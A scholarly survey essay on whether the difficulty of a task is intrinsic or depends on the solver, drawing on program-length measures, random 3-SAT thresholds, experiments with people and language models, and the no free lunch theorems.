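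Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that one can program a machine to fail the easy questions and pass the hard ones, so no order of difficulty holds for all solvers, at least if every possible program counts as a solver. They nevertheless use this point to argue for intrinsic difficulty. Psychologists can measure how hard a question is by giving it to a sample of people, but there is no typical population of machines to sample from, so the difficulty has to come from the question itself. That is a good reason to want an intrinsic scale, but the scale can't be expected to predict which questions will be hard for an unfamiliar machine, because that machine could be one that fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones.

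*SuperARC*, a more recent test for AI models by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, has the same basis. It estimates the complexity of sequences partly by running a very large number of small programs and recording their outputs. Models built for forecasting continued the sequences less accurately as complexity rose. In one experiment, the models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences. On sequences with a simple recursive structure, one model was right 70% of the time, but two others barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so a short description did not make these sequences easy for every model. On random sequences all the models did about equally badly, and no solver could do better, since nothing in a random sequence indicates the next digit.

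### From letter series to tasks in general

In the C-test, the program that generates the series is also the solution. In most tasks the two differ, and *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) argues that the complexity of the solution determines a task's difficulty. A maze may take thousands of bits to describe, but the short rule "keep your right hand on the wall" solves many complicated mazes.

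This is why he defines difficulty by the steps needed to find an acceptable policy. The steps are those of Levin search, including the verification that the policy's average result is within a set tolerance of the best possible. Their logarithm equals the smallest value, over all acceptable policies, of

policy length + log₂(steps per trial) + log₂(trials needed to verify the policy).

The verification term matters when luck affects the results. Suppose the best possible success rate is 100% and the tolerance is 10 percentage points. By Hernández-Orallo's formula, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time takes about 73 trials to verify with 95% confidence, which adds 6.2 to the difficulty. A policy that succeeds 91% of the time is barely acceptable, so it takes about 3,100 trials, which adds 11.6.

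Tolerance can also change which policy is best. In one of his examples, a task that psychologists have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals, the animal sees two panels with dots of different sizes and has to choose the panel with fewer dots. A simple policy samples random points on each panel and chooses the less dark panel, without counting. With 10 points per panel it is right about 75% of the time, and with 50 points about 85%. Many animal studies treat 80% as success, so 50 points would be enough and 10 would not. The extra points multiply the running time by about five, which adds about 2.3 to the difficulty. If the standard were near perfection, no number of points would be enough, because a few large dots can be darker than many small ones. The solver would then need a longer program that counts the dots.

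The number of trials allowed also affects difficulty. Suppose the task is to recite a long text, and the solver sees the correct text after each attempt. A policy has to contain the whole text in compressed form to succeed on the first attempt, but it can succeed from the second attempt onwards just by copying what it has seen.

The definition measures difficulty for one idealised solver, even if a defender of intrinsic difficulty counts the tolerance and the number of trials as part of the task. This solver starts with no knowledge and tries all programs in order of length and running time. No child, dolphin or language model learns this way. Other solvers' search effort resembles the idealised solver's only if their knowledge doesn't favour some policies over others that are equally simple.

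### The difficulty of a single instance

Single instances remain a problem for this approach. As Hernández-Orallo notes, 6/3 looks easier than 1252/626, but the answer to both is 2, so a program that prints "2" solves either one. 13528/13528 also looks easy, but only to a solver with a shortcut for dividing a number by itself. He concludes that an instance has a difficulty only relative to a task. To measure it, he takes the policies that require the least effort for the whole task at each level of tolerance, then picks the least demanding of these that also handles the instance. A simple policy that covers only constant steps and constant ratios can continue "aaaaaaa" but not "aacaeag", so the second series is harder.

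Pekka Orponen, Ker-I Ko, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe had already proposed a stricter solution for yes-or-no tasks. The instance complexity of x, for a given time limit, is the length of the shortest program that answers x correctly within the limit and, on every other instance, outputs either the correct answer or "don't know". This rules out the program that just prints "yes" for a 3-SAT formula, because it would be wrong about other formulas. A program could recognise this one formula and output "don't know" for the rest, but it would have to contain a description of the formula. Instance complexity is therefore never much larger than description length, if the program has enough time to check the match.

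They also proved that a task is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit, the instance complexity of all its instances stays below a fixed number. A fast algorithm for the whole task is a single program that handles every instance, which proves one direction. Conversely, suppose that programs of at most 50 bits are enough for all instances. Only finitely many such programs are never wrong, so an algorithm can run them all on any instance, and at least one will answer. It follows that if P and NP differ, then for every polynomial time limit and every number, some 3-SAT formulas have an instance complexity above that number.

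Measuring difficulty by program length gives single instances a kind of difficulty despite the stored-answer argument, because a stored answer adds to the program's length. But program length measures how much a program must contain, not how long it takes to find the program. It is also always small for short instances, because a short program can memorise them.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth, a measure from 1988, is roughly the least running time among programs that output an object and are at most a few bits longer than the shortest one. A row of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. The random password is also shallow, because its shortest program just contains the password and prints it. It is hard to guess only because the guesser lacks information.

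A complete table of the best moves in chess is probably very deep. A program of a few thousand bits could encode the rules and compute the table, but chess has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and the program would take at least one step for each. Kt hardly reflects this running time because it counts only the logarithm, and the logarithm of 10⁴⁴ is about 146, much less than the length of the program. Depth distinguishes tasks that are hard because the solver lacks information from those that require a very long computation even when the solver has all the information.

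Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. So if a solver already has the chess table, someone or something must have done the long computation earlier. Of the measures in this section, depth comes closest to a minimum amount of computation that knowledge cannot remove, although a solver that inherits the table does none of that computation itself.

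### Does the order survive a change of machine?

The most serious objection to Kt as intrinsic difficulty is that a different reference machine can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose a 20-bit program solves task A in 2¹⁰ steps, and a 12-bit program solves task B in 2²⁰ steps. On this machine A is easier. A second machine might differ only in that B's program is 5 bits shorter, perhaps because one of its operations is a single built-in instruction, and on that machine B is easier.

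| Solution | Program length | Steps | Kt | Approximate search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, both machines | 20 bits | 2¹⁰ | 30 | 1.1 billion steps |
| B, first machine | 12 bits | 2²⁰ | 32 | 4.3 billion steps |
| B, second machine | 7 bits | 2²⁰ | 27 | 134 million steps |

B is four times as hard to find as A on the first machine, but only one-eighth as hard on the second. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, which limits the change only to within some constant that may be far more than 5 bits.

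Changing the reference machine also affects comparisons between solvers. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance across all computable environments, weighting an environment of complexity K by 2^(−K). If a new reference machine makes an environment's description 5 bits shorter, that environment counts 32 times as much. Hernández-Orallo objects that one can obtain virtually any measure of performance by choosing the machine.

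Large differences survive a change of language, but the theorem guarantees the order of two descriptions only if their lengths differ by more than 2c, because each task's value can shift by up to c, in opposite directions. If the interpreter is one kilobyte long, c is about 8,000 bits and the gap has to exceed 16,000. With two very simple languages, c might be only 200 bits, and the gap would have to exceed 400. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the visible universe has performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations, or roughly 2⁴⁰⁰, since the Big Bang. Every solution that Levin search could ever have found therefore has a Kt of about 400 or less, and the theorem does not fix the order of any two of them, let alone of series with difficulties between 7 and 14.

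The theorem describes the worst case, however, and two machines that people actually use may agree much more closely. The other main reply builds on this by setting aside contrived machines, such as one with a particular password built into it. Perhaps all natural machines, such as those with a few basic instructions, give nearly the same order. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to make this precise by treating natural machines as those that other machines can easily imitate. He imagined machines imitating one another at random and asked whether the process would settle on stable probabilities, which would measure how natural each machine is. He proved that it doesn't settle for the set of all machines, though it can for some restricted sets.

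There is no single standard for what makes a reference machine natural. A machine with few instructions may be natural to a mathematician, but people find faces, melodies and the alphabet simple, and a program for any of these on a minimal machine would be long. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* restricts programs to those that a model of human thinking with limited resources can run. A system built on this idea solved 28 of 38 number series from an IQ test, which is better than the average person. This suggests that description length is useful for predicting what people can solve if the reference machine resembles a person, though it then measures difficulty relative to people.

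### Counting the minimum number of actions

Benchmark designers have recently tried a simpler intrinsic measure for AI agents that carry out tasks using a browser, a command line or a robot. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, define a task's intrinsic horizon as the minimum number of effective actions that an optimal policy needs. In their example, buying wireless headphones for less than $200 on a website takes eight actions, including searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and paying. The task's intrinsic horizon is still eight if an agent takes 50 actions to complete it.

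This separates the length of the task from the agent's inefficiency, but it requires a fixed list of actions because the interface, like the reference machine, determines what counts as a single step. If the website added a button that combined searching and filtering, the horizon would drop to seven even though the buyer wants the same thing. An agent that could send orders directly to the shop's computer might need only one action.

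It also requires knowing the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues suggest getting this from expert demonstrations, solver programs known to find the best route, or formal specifications of the task. A demonstration alone proves only that the task can be done in the number of actions the expert took, since the expert may have missed a shorter way.

Wang and colleagues made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 attempts by models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families. Success fell sharply beyond a certain length, which depended on the kind of task. Models failed web tasks after very few extensions, but could handle more extensions in database and operating-system tasks. The method may explain part of this difference, because one extension can add a single permission check in one domain and three filtering operations in another.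 Even so, Wang and colleagues conclude that no single definition of a long task fits every domain.

Even an exact count of the actions a task requires would not measure the effort of finding them. Logging in to the account with the 40-bit password takes two actions, typing the password and pressing a key. The count is the same for the owner, who knows the password, and for a thief, who still has to guess it.

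## Random constraint problems: which instances are hard, and for whom

A few rare instances can cause a high worst-case running time, so since the early 1990s researchers have tried to predict the difficulty of ordinary instances from their constrainedness, which is the number of conditions an instance imposes relative to its size. They generate instances at random so that they can vary constrainedness while everything else stays typical. Constrainedness is defined without reference to any solver, but it predicts the running times of many algorithms and the error rates of people, so it is one of the better candidates for an order of difficulty that all solvers share.

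### The threshold in random 3-SAT

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, give this example of a 3-SAT formula with five variables:

(not x₃ or not x₄ or x₅) and (x₂ or x₃ or not x₄) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃)

Each bracket is a clause. Any assignment with x₁ and x₄ false is a solution, because it makes all three clauses true. Each clause rules out one of the eight combinations of its three variables, and therefore 4 of the 32 possible assignments. One assignment is ruled out twice, so together the clauses rule out 11 and leave 21 solutions.

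To generate a random formula with n variables and m clauses, one picks three variables at random for each clause and puts "not" in front of each with probability 1/2. The constrainedness is the ratio m/n, which is 0.6 in the example. As this ratio rises, the share of random formulas that have a solution falls from nearly all to almost none. For large n this drop is abrupt, and physicists have calculated that it happens at about 4.267 clauses per variable.

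Mathematicians took decades to confirm that such a point exists. Ehud Friedgut proved in the 1990s that the drop becomes steeper and steeper as n grows, but his theorem left open whether its location keeps shifting with n. As Gamarnik (2026) recounts in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, Carenini proved in 2026 that the location settles at a fixed value for clauses of three or more variables, and OpenAI soon followed with another proof. The exact value for 3-SAT is still a prediction, though it has a tight upper bound. Vorobyev (2026), in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*, proved that large random formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable almost never have a solution. The best lower bound, 3.52, comes from analyzing fast algorithms that almost always find a solution below that ratio, so typical formulas there are easy for any solver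 that can run one of these algorithms.

The average number of solutions is a poor guide to the threshold. Each new clause rules out an eighth of the remaining assignments on average, so the average number for n variables and m clauses is 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, this is about 220,000, although many such formulas have no solution. A minority with enormous numbers of solutions raises the average.

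OpenAI's proof, as Gamarnik explains it, uses frozen variables, which have the same value in every solution of a formula. A new three-variable clause eliminates all the remaining solutions only if all three variables are frozen at values that violate it. If half the variables are frozen, each variable in a random clause has a one in four chance of being frozen at the wrong value, so the clause eliminates all the solutions with probability 1/64. Frozen variables may also explain why search can be slow, because a solver that guesses one wrongly can't succeed until it changes that guess, and it may do a lot of work first.

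In small formulas the change is gradual and happens at a higher ratio. With three variables, only eight clauses are possible, and the formula has a solution until all eight have appeared. Random draws need about 22 clauses on average to produce all eight, a ratio of 7.2.

### Easy, hard, easy

In 1991 Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor reported that for several NP-complete tasks the hardest random instances lie close to such a threshold. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found the same for random 3-SAT in 1992, where the work peaked at about 4.3 clauses per variable. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) shows the pattern with the solver MiniSat on 75-variable formulas. The median number of guesses MiniSat makes rises to a sharp peak near 4.26 clauses per variable and then falls.

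MiniSat and its relatives guess a value for one variable, work out what follows, and go back when they reach a contradiction. In the example above, guessing that x₃ and x₄ are true forces x₅ to be true, because nothing else can satisfy the first clause. With few clauses, most guesses leave plenty of solutions, so the program rarely goes back. With very many clauses, a wrong guess soon leads to a contradiction, so the program can discard a large group of assignments at once. Near the threshold there are few solutions or none, and contradictions appear only after many guesses.

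Formulas above the threshold are easy only in comparison with those at the threshold. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that, at any fixed ratio well above the threshold, programs that reason in this way need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The exponent is smaller at high ratios, but a large formula with a ratio of 8 can still take longer than a small one at the threshold. This order of difficulty therefore holds only among formulas of similar size.

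The ratio of clauses to variables at which formulas become hard also depends on the algorithm. In 2000 Cristian Coarfa and colleagues measured how running time grew with the number of variables for three solvers that work on different principles. For two of them, growth changed from polynomial to exponential at about 3.8 clauses per variable. The third builds a compact diagram of all the solutions instead of looking for one, and its running time became exponential somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 clauses per variable. Formulas with one clause per variable are therefore hard for this solver, though trivial for MiniSat.

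The ratio of clauses to variables indicates difficulty only for formulas drawn at random. A formula with 4.267 clauses per variable can be solved immediately by setting every variable to true if each clause contains at least one variable without a "not". Any measure based on constrainedness therefore describes an instance as a typical member of some family, and the same instance can belong to several families.

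### Clusters of solutions

The most ambitious explanation of the peak is based on how the solutions are arranged. Two solutions are neighbours if they differ in only one or a few variables. According to *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers* (2025), the solutions of a large random formula break up into exponentially many clusters as the ratio rises, and at a higher ratio the largest clusters contain nearly all the solutions. A solver that improves its assignment by small changes then cannot move from one cluster to another without passing through assignments that are not solutions. A solver that fixes variables one by one may combine values from different clusters that do not occur together in any solution.

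Clustering alone does not make instances hard for every method, so it does not establish difficulty as a geometric fact about the task. In 3-SAT, physicists place the point where solutions break up into clusters at a ratio of about 3.86 clauses per variable, well below the satisfiability threshold. But survey propagation, which Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced in 2002, solves very large formulas at ratios of about 4.2 by estimating how each variable behaves across clusters. With four or more variables per clause, existing algorithms almost never find solutions once these have collected in the largest clusters.

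In 2014, Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan found a more precise obstacle, now called the overlap gap property. The overlap of two solutions is the share of variables on which they agree. In the simplest version, a family of random formulas has the property if no two solutions have an overlap in some middle range, say between 60% and 80%.

The gap defeats stable algorithms, which change their output only slightly when one clause of the input changes. The argument runs as follows:

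1. Run the algorithm on a random formula and keep the output.
2. Replace the formula's clauses one at a time until all of them are new, and run the algorithm again after each replacement.
3. Compare every output with the original one. The overlap starts at 100% and ends near 50%, since solutions of unrelated formulas agree only by chance.
4. Each step changes the output only slightly, so at some point the overlap must lie between 60% and 80%.

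If the gap also holds between solutions of different formulas in this chain, the output at that point cannot be a solution, so the algorithm fails on at least one of the formulas. The proof doesn't use any details of how the algorithm works, so one theorem can rule out many methods.

In 2021, Guy Bresler and Brice Huang applied a refined version of the argument to random k-SAT, in which each clause has k variables. They ruled out all algorithms that compute their output with low-degree polynomials, a class that includes many local and message-passing methods. Their theorem applies when k is large, so it does not cover 3-SAT. With 100 variables per clause, leaving out smaller terms, it rules these algorithms out from about 33% of the threshold ratio. The best algorithm with a proof of success works up to about 7%. Between 7% and the threshold, most formulas have solutions, but nobody has proved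 that a fast algorithm finds them.

### A clustered problem with an easy solution

Random XORSAT shows that the step from geometry to difficulty can fail completely. Its conditions are about parity: each says whether the number of true variables among three must be odd or even. Consider these three:

- x, y and z: odd
- x, y and w: even
- y, z and w: even

Adding the first two conditions cancels x and y, which appear in both, and leaves the condition that exactly one of z and w is true. Combined with the last condition, this makes y true. That leaves two solutions, one with x and z true and w false, and the other with x and z false and w true. They differ in three of the four variables, and changing any single variable in either solution violates at least one condition.

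The same thing happens in large systems. Random systems of this kind have solutions up to about 0.918 conditions per variable, and from about 0.818 the solutions form clusters that are far apart. They also have the overlap gap property, and methods that improve an assignment step by step take exponential time. Yet Gaussian elimination, which adds conditions together to remove variables as above, finds a solution or proves there is none in about n³ steps. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not stable. Changing one condition from odd to even can change a large share of the variables in its output.

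Parity problems can have an overlap gap and still be easy, because Gaussian elimination exploits their unusual algebraic structure. That method stops working if a few of the conditions are wrong and the task is to satisfy as many as possible. But the gap also occurs in easy problems that don't need such algebra. In 2024, Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm proved that finding the shortest path between two points in certain random networks has the overlap gap property. Even low-degree polynomials, which the gap usually rules out, can solve this problem. The gap therefore supports lower bounds only for particular classes of solver, and each class needs a separate proof.

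Parity also shows that an instance's difficulty for one good solver may be a poor predictor of its difficulty for another. A parity condition on three variables is equivalent to four 3-SAT clauses, one for each combination it forbids. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) used a classic family of such formulas, built from networks. Each link in the network is a variable, and each junction requires an odd or an even number of its links to be true. The number of junctions that require an odd number is odd, so the junctions' counts of true links would have to add up to an odd total. No assignment can achieve this, because each true link is counted once at each of its two ends, which makes the total even.

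Verma compared ladder-shaped networks with densely interwoven ones, keeping the number of clauses per variable nearly the same. The solver Glucose, which works like MiniSat, ran into far more contradictions on the interwoven networks, with a median of 5,550 at about 60 variables, compared with 117 on the ladders. Theorists have proved that the kind of reasoning Glucose uses needs exponentially many steps on such interwoven networks but only polynomially many on ladders. However, both kinds of network are equally easy for a solver that adds up the parity conditions, because the sum cancels every variable and leaves the false statement that zero is odd.

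No theorem yet proves a comparable separation for random 3-SAT. No known method solves its threshold formulas quickly in practice, but even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that these formulas are hard, because it would concern only the worst case. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis also applies to threshold formulas, but only at sizes no computer could store. The claim that these formulas are hard for every solver is a conjecture, supported mainly by the failure of many very different algorithms.

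### People near the threshold

Franco and colleagues tested whether thresholds also predict what people find hard. They recruited 24 people for 3-SAT and 23 others for the travelling salesman problem, in which participants decided whether a route through all the cities could stay within a given length. They compared the results with those of their earlier experiment on the knapsack problem, in which participants decided whether some selection of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit.

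In the 3-SAT task, each clause appeared as a light bulb with three switches underneath. Clicking a switch set its variable in every clause, and a bulb lit up when its clause was true. Participants had to decide whether all the bulbs could be on together, and could make at most 20 clicks.

| Task | Size | Instances per person | Time limit | Mean accuracy | Fall in the odds of a correct answer near the threshold |
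|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables | 64 | 110 seconds | 87% | about fivefold |
| Travelling salesman | 20 cities | 72 | 40 seconds | 85% | about eightfold |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 72 | 25 seconds | 83% | about fourfold |

The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one. If someone gets 95% of the other instances right, a fivefold fall in the odds means they get about 79% right near the threshold. In the two tasks that let people choose how long to spend, they also spent longer on threshold instances, by roughly 16 seconds in 3-SAT and 5 seconds in the travelling salesman problem.

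Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024) found the effect again in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, a brain-scanning study in which 20 people each attempted 56 knapsack instances. Constrainedness in this task is the target value divided by the total value of all the items. A very low target is almost always reachable and a very high one almost never, and people can often see this without finding the best selection. Mean accuracy was 78%, and the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high near the threshold. Performance on knapsack tasks was only weakly related to scores on tests of working memory and other basic abilities.

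These results favour a shared order, but a participant could produce much of the pattern without any search. In the 3-SAT experiment, formulas away from the threshold had either 10 clauses (about 8.4 solutions on average) or 35 (about 0.3), and threshold formulas had 24 (about 1.3). Away from the threshold, a participant who answered "yes" when there were few bulbs and "no" when there were many would therefore be right most of the time. At the threshold, exactly half of the chosen instances had a solution, so the number of bulbs did not help.

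People did more than this. Their average accuracy was 87%, and half of the instances were near the threshold. Even if they got all the others right, they must have got at least 74% of the near-threshold instances right, where guessing would give 50%. In all three tasks, they were also more accurate on solvable instances that had more solutions. But it is unclear how much of the difference between easy and hard instances comes from search and how much from good guesses.

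Franco and colleagues also measured how narrowly an instance passes or fails. For the travelling salesman problem, this is the gap between the allowed length and the length of the shortest possible route, scaled for the size of the map. They call the measure instance complexity, but it is unrelated to the program-length measure of the same name. It explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling salesman instances, 47% between knapsack instances, and only 17% between 3-SAT instances. In 3-SAT, it is zero for every formula with a solution, so it can't distinguish between those formulas.

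The gap between the limit and the true shortest length is a property of the instance, but its ability to predict difficulty may reflect how solvers estimate more than how they search. A person who judges the shortest route by eye, with an error of a few per cent, will err most often when the limit is close to the true length, as will any other solver that estimates. A solver that calculates exactly need not find close cases harder.

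People differed most clearly from solvers in the time they took. They spent about 8 seconds longer on over-constrained 3-SAT formulas than on those near the threshold, whereas a program such as MiniSat finishes the over-constrained ones sooner. This is probably because over-constrained formulas take longer to read. Franco and colleagues estimate that each additional clause took a participant about 2 seconds, so the 11 extra clauses added more time than participants saved by avoiding the threshold effect. The order of difficulty is the same for people and programs if human difficulty is measured by accuracy instead of time.

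Whether an instance had a solution also affected people's accuracy differently across tasks, which constrainedness does not predict. People were less accurate on 3-SAT formulas with a solution than on those without one, but showed no clear difference in the other two tasks.

### Sahni-k

Researchers have also graded knapsack instances by how far a simple greedy strategy has to be extended to solve them. The strategy repeatedly adds the item with the most value per unit of weight among those that still fit. In 1975 Sartaj Sahni proposed trying every set of k items as a starting point and filling the remaining capacity greedily. An instance's Sahni-k is the smallest k at which this finds the best selection.

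Suppose a knapsack holds 10 kilograms. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 9, while B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 7. The greedy strategy takes A, after which nothing else fits. B and C fit together and are worth 14. Starting with B leads the greedy strategy to add C, so the Sahni-k is 1. If the knapsack held 11 kilograms, the greedy strategy would take A and B for a value of 16, which is the best possible, and the Sahni-k would be 0.

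Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts reported in 2016 that people found the best selection less often as Sahni-k rose, probably because people also begin with the items that look like the best value and then make changes. This is evidence about human strategies, but it doesn't make Sahni-k an intrinsic measure of difficulty. Another standard method fills in a table with a row for each item and a column for each kilogram of capacity. It needs 30 entries for the first knapsack, which has the higher Sahni-k, and 33 for the second, so the first is slightly easier for this method.

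### Language models near the threshold

In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) gave language models about 5,000 formulas with at most 10 variables. In the main version, each variable was a dish and each clause was a diner. A diner was satisfied if the order included a dish they liked or left out one they disliked, and the model had to find an order that satisfied every diner or report that none existed.

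GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well at low and high clause-to-variable ratios but fell to about 10% correct near the threshold. They also did better when a larger share of all assignments were solutions. One would expect this pattern from plausible guessing, because many guesses succeed when there are few clauses and "no solution" is a safe answer when there are many, but neither approach works in between.

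DeepSeek R1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, did better near the threshold than the other models did on easy formulas. Its accuracy barely depended on the number of solutions. Its written reasoning looked like a search in which it made guesses, worked out their consequences and went back to earlier choices, though it made slips, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses. Its token count stayed high for over-constrained formulas because it tried several approaches before concluding that no solution existed. In this respect, R1's effort resembled the time people took more than a SAT solver's running time.

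Zhang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on formulas with 75 variables, and none showed the easy–hard–easy pattern. Most answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5 and close to zero from 5.0 upwards, which reflects the share of satisfiable formulas at each ratio rather than the difficulty of the formulas. Zhang and colleagues also asked each model how many guesses it had made, but the reported counts did not peak at the threshold either.

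To remove the advantage of always giving the same answer, the test paired each unsolvable formula with a solvable one that differed by a single small edit, and counted a pair as correct only if a model got both right. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right at 25 variables and 35% at 50, although only about a fifth of the 50-variable runs finished. Size clearly made the task harder for these models, as it does for SAT solvers, even where constrainedness did not.

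Verma's parity formulas test the shared order more directly, because the two kinds of network have almost the same ratio. Llama 3.3 was right on 38% of the ladders and 18% of the interwoven networks, and Mistral Large 3 on 47% and 30%. Llama 4 reversed the order, with 22% and 53%. Verma concludes that this kind of hardness is a property of the instance and solver together. The result is weaker than it looks, however, because the formulas had only 12 to 30 variables. At the smaller of these sizes, Glucose needed only three to four times as much work on the interwoven networks as on the ladders, compared with about 50 times as much at 60 variables. The models also only had to answer yes or no, so they could guess, and renaming the variables and reordering the clauses changed some of the results drastically.

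The number of tokens a reasoning model uses is further evidence against a shared order of difficulty. In Verma's main test, Nemotron 3 Ultra had a limit of 16,384 tokens. On random formulas with a ratio of about 6, which were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose, it used up the limit in all 28 runs in which it gave an answer. On the parity formulas, it wrote more for the ladders than for the interwoven networks, but this difference disappeared with twice the limit and larger formulas.

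Most of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their accuracies do not show what current systems can do. Access to tools matters even more. When Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the menus into formulas and pass them to a SAT solver, it got nearly 100% right at every ratio. With the solver, the model only had to translate, and translation does not become harder near the threshold.

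### What small instances can show

The theory of thresholds concerns formulas with many variables, but people can attempt only tiny ones. With five variables, a program that tries all 32 assignments settles any of Franco and colleagues' formulas in a tiny fraction of a second. If a formula has no solution, the program must try all 32, whether the formula is near the threshold or far above it. The six knapsack items allow only 64 selections. Exponential growth can't explain why such small instances are hard, so people's errors near the threshold don't show that they face the same obstacle as MiniSat does with 75 variables.

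The threshold is also different for small formulas. Franco and colleagues found that half of their random five-variable formulas had a solution at a ratio of 4.8, so they used that figure instead of 4.267. Test designers don't always make this adjustment. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests for language models, cites 4.267 and varies difficulty by using ratios from 2.5 to 4.5 on formulas with 4 to 12 variables. If each clause has three variables, its smallest formulas are more likely than not to have a solution even at a ratio of 4.5.

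Small instances provide some evidence that different solvers rank the instances within each task similarly by difficulty. An instance with many solutions is usually easier than one of the same size with few, for people, early language models and programs that guess and backtrack. This may simply be because any method that tries plausible candidates succeeds sooner when more of them are right.

When different tasks are compared, the same experiment is evidence against an order of difficulty shared by people and computers. Franco and colleagues used pilot tests to choose sizes and time limits for 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem so that people would get about 85% right in both. By that standard, five variables in 110 seconds and 20 cities in 40 seconds are about equally hard. For a computer, trying every assignment for a five-variable formula with 24 clauses takes at most 768 clause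 checks, while a standard exact method for 20 cities takes about 400 million steps. People can see a good route on a map but have no comparable way to see a solution to a set of clauses.

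## What the no free lunch theorems show about difficulty

The start of a letter series, unlike a 3-SAT formula, does not determine its own answer, because different rules continue "a, d, g, j" with different letters. A learner, which is a solver that infers a rule from examples, therefore needs something besides its data to choose between rules that fit the data equally well. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of these rules to others. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that no bias beats any other on average, if the average gives equal weight to every possible rule. Researchers call this and related results the no free lunch theorems, and often cite them to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. The theorems also seem to imply that no rule is easy or hard to learn in itself.

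### The theorem for learning

Suppose two switches control a lamp, and a learner has seen what happens in three of the four possible settings:

| Left switch | Right switch | Lamp | If one switch is enough | If it works like a staircase light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| down | down | off | off | off |
| down | up | on | on | on |
| up | down | on | on | on |
| up | up | not seen | on | off |

A function here is any complete assignment of "on" or "off" to the four settings, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. The three observations leave only the two in the table, which differ in the last row. Whether a learner predicts "on" or "off" for that row, it is right for exactly one of the two. The same is true for each of the eight possible sets of three observations, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16 functions, which is also the average for tossing a coin.

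Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that with n inputs and k possible labels, k^(n−m) functions fit any m examples. Each label for an unseen input is correct under 1/k of these functions.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a more general theorem that also covers noisy data. It assumes that only errors on inputs outside the training data count, that each prediction is either right or wrong, and that errors are averaged over all functions with equal weight. With two labels, every learning algorithm then has an expected error of one half. This includes cross-validation, which tests several algorithms on held-back data and chooses the one with the fewest errors, and "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one with the most.

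Some learners do have an advantage if the score is the squared error, as Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper. If "on" counts as 1 and "off" as 0, a learner that predicts 0.5 for the unseen setting has a squared error of 0.25 in either case, while one that predicts 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5. Predicting 0.5 is therefore better even without any information about the lamp.

### The theorem for search

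In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar result for solvers that look for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function and learn its value only at the points they test. The theorem assumes finitely many points and values, counts each point once even if the solver returns to it, and ignores computing time. Averaged over all such functions, every search algorithm has the same probability of finding any given sequence of values. An algorithm that always climbs is therefore no better on average at finding a maximum than one that always descends.

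An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box either contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible cases. A searcher finds the first coin in the first box opened in four cases, in the second box in two, and in the third in one. In the remaining case, there is no coin. These numbers are the same for every order of opening the boxes, even if the searcher chooses each box based on what the earlier ones contained.

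### From the theorems to solver-relativity

The argument that learning difficulty is relative to the solver has three steps:

1. Averaged over all functions, all learners predict unseen cases equally well.
2. So when one learner does better than another, the reason is a match between its inductive bias and the functions it meets.
3. So how hard a function is to learn depends on the learner's inductive bias.

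The theorem establishes step 1 under its assumptions. For step 2, Wolpert and Macready show that an algorithm's performance is the sum, over all functions, of how well it does on each function times the probability of meeting that function. They call a good match between the algorithm and these probabilities "alignment". If one switch is enough for 90% of the lamps that fit the three observations, and the rest work like staircase lights, a learner that predicts "on" is right 90% of the time and one that predicts "off" is right 10% of the time.

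Step 3 follows for individual functions. The one-switch lamp is easy and the staircase light is hard for the learner that predicts "on", and the reverse is true for the other learner. Therefore, no difficulty value or ranking holds for all possible learners. No single function requires every learner to see examples either, because a learner with that function built in needs none.

None of this requires the uniform average. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) reject Wolpert's claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent, but defend a weaker claim that is enough for step 3. For any algorithm that draws conclusions from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

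Taken literally, the uniform average even supports the intrinsic view, because predicting a function picked uniformly at random from all possible functions is equally hard for every learner. Learners perform differently only when some functions are more likely than others, or when they are compared on a single function.

### Do patternless functions distort the average?

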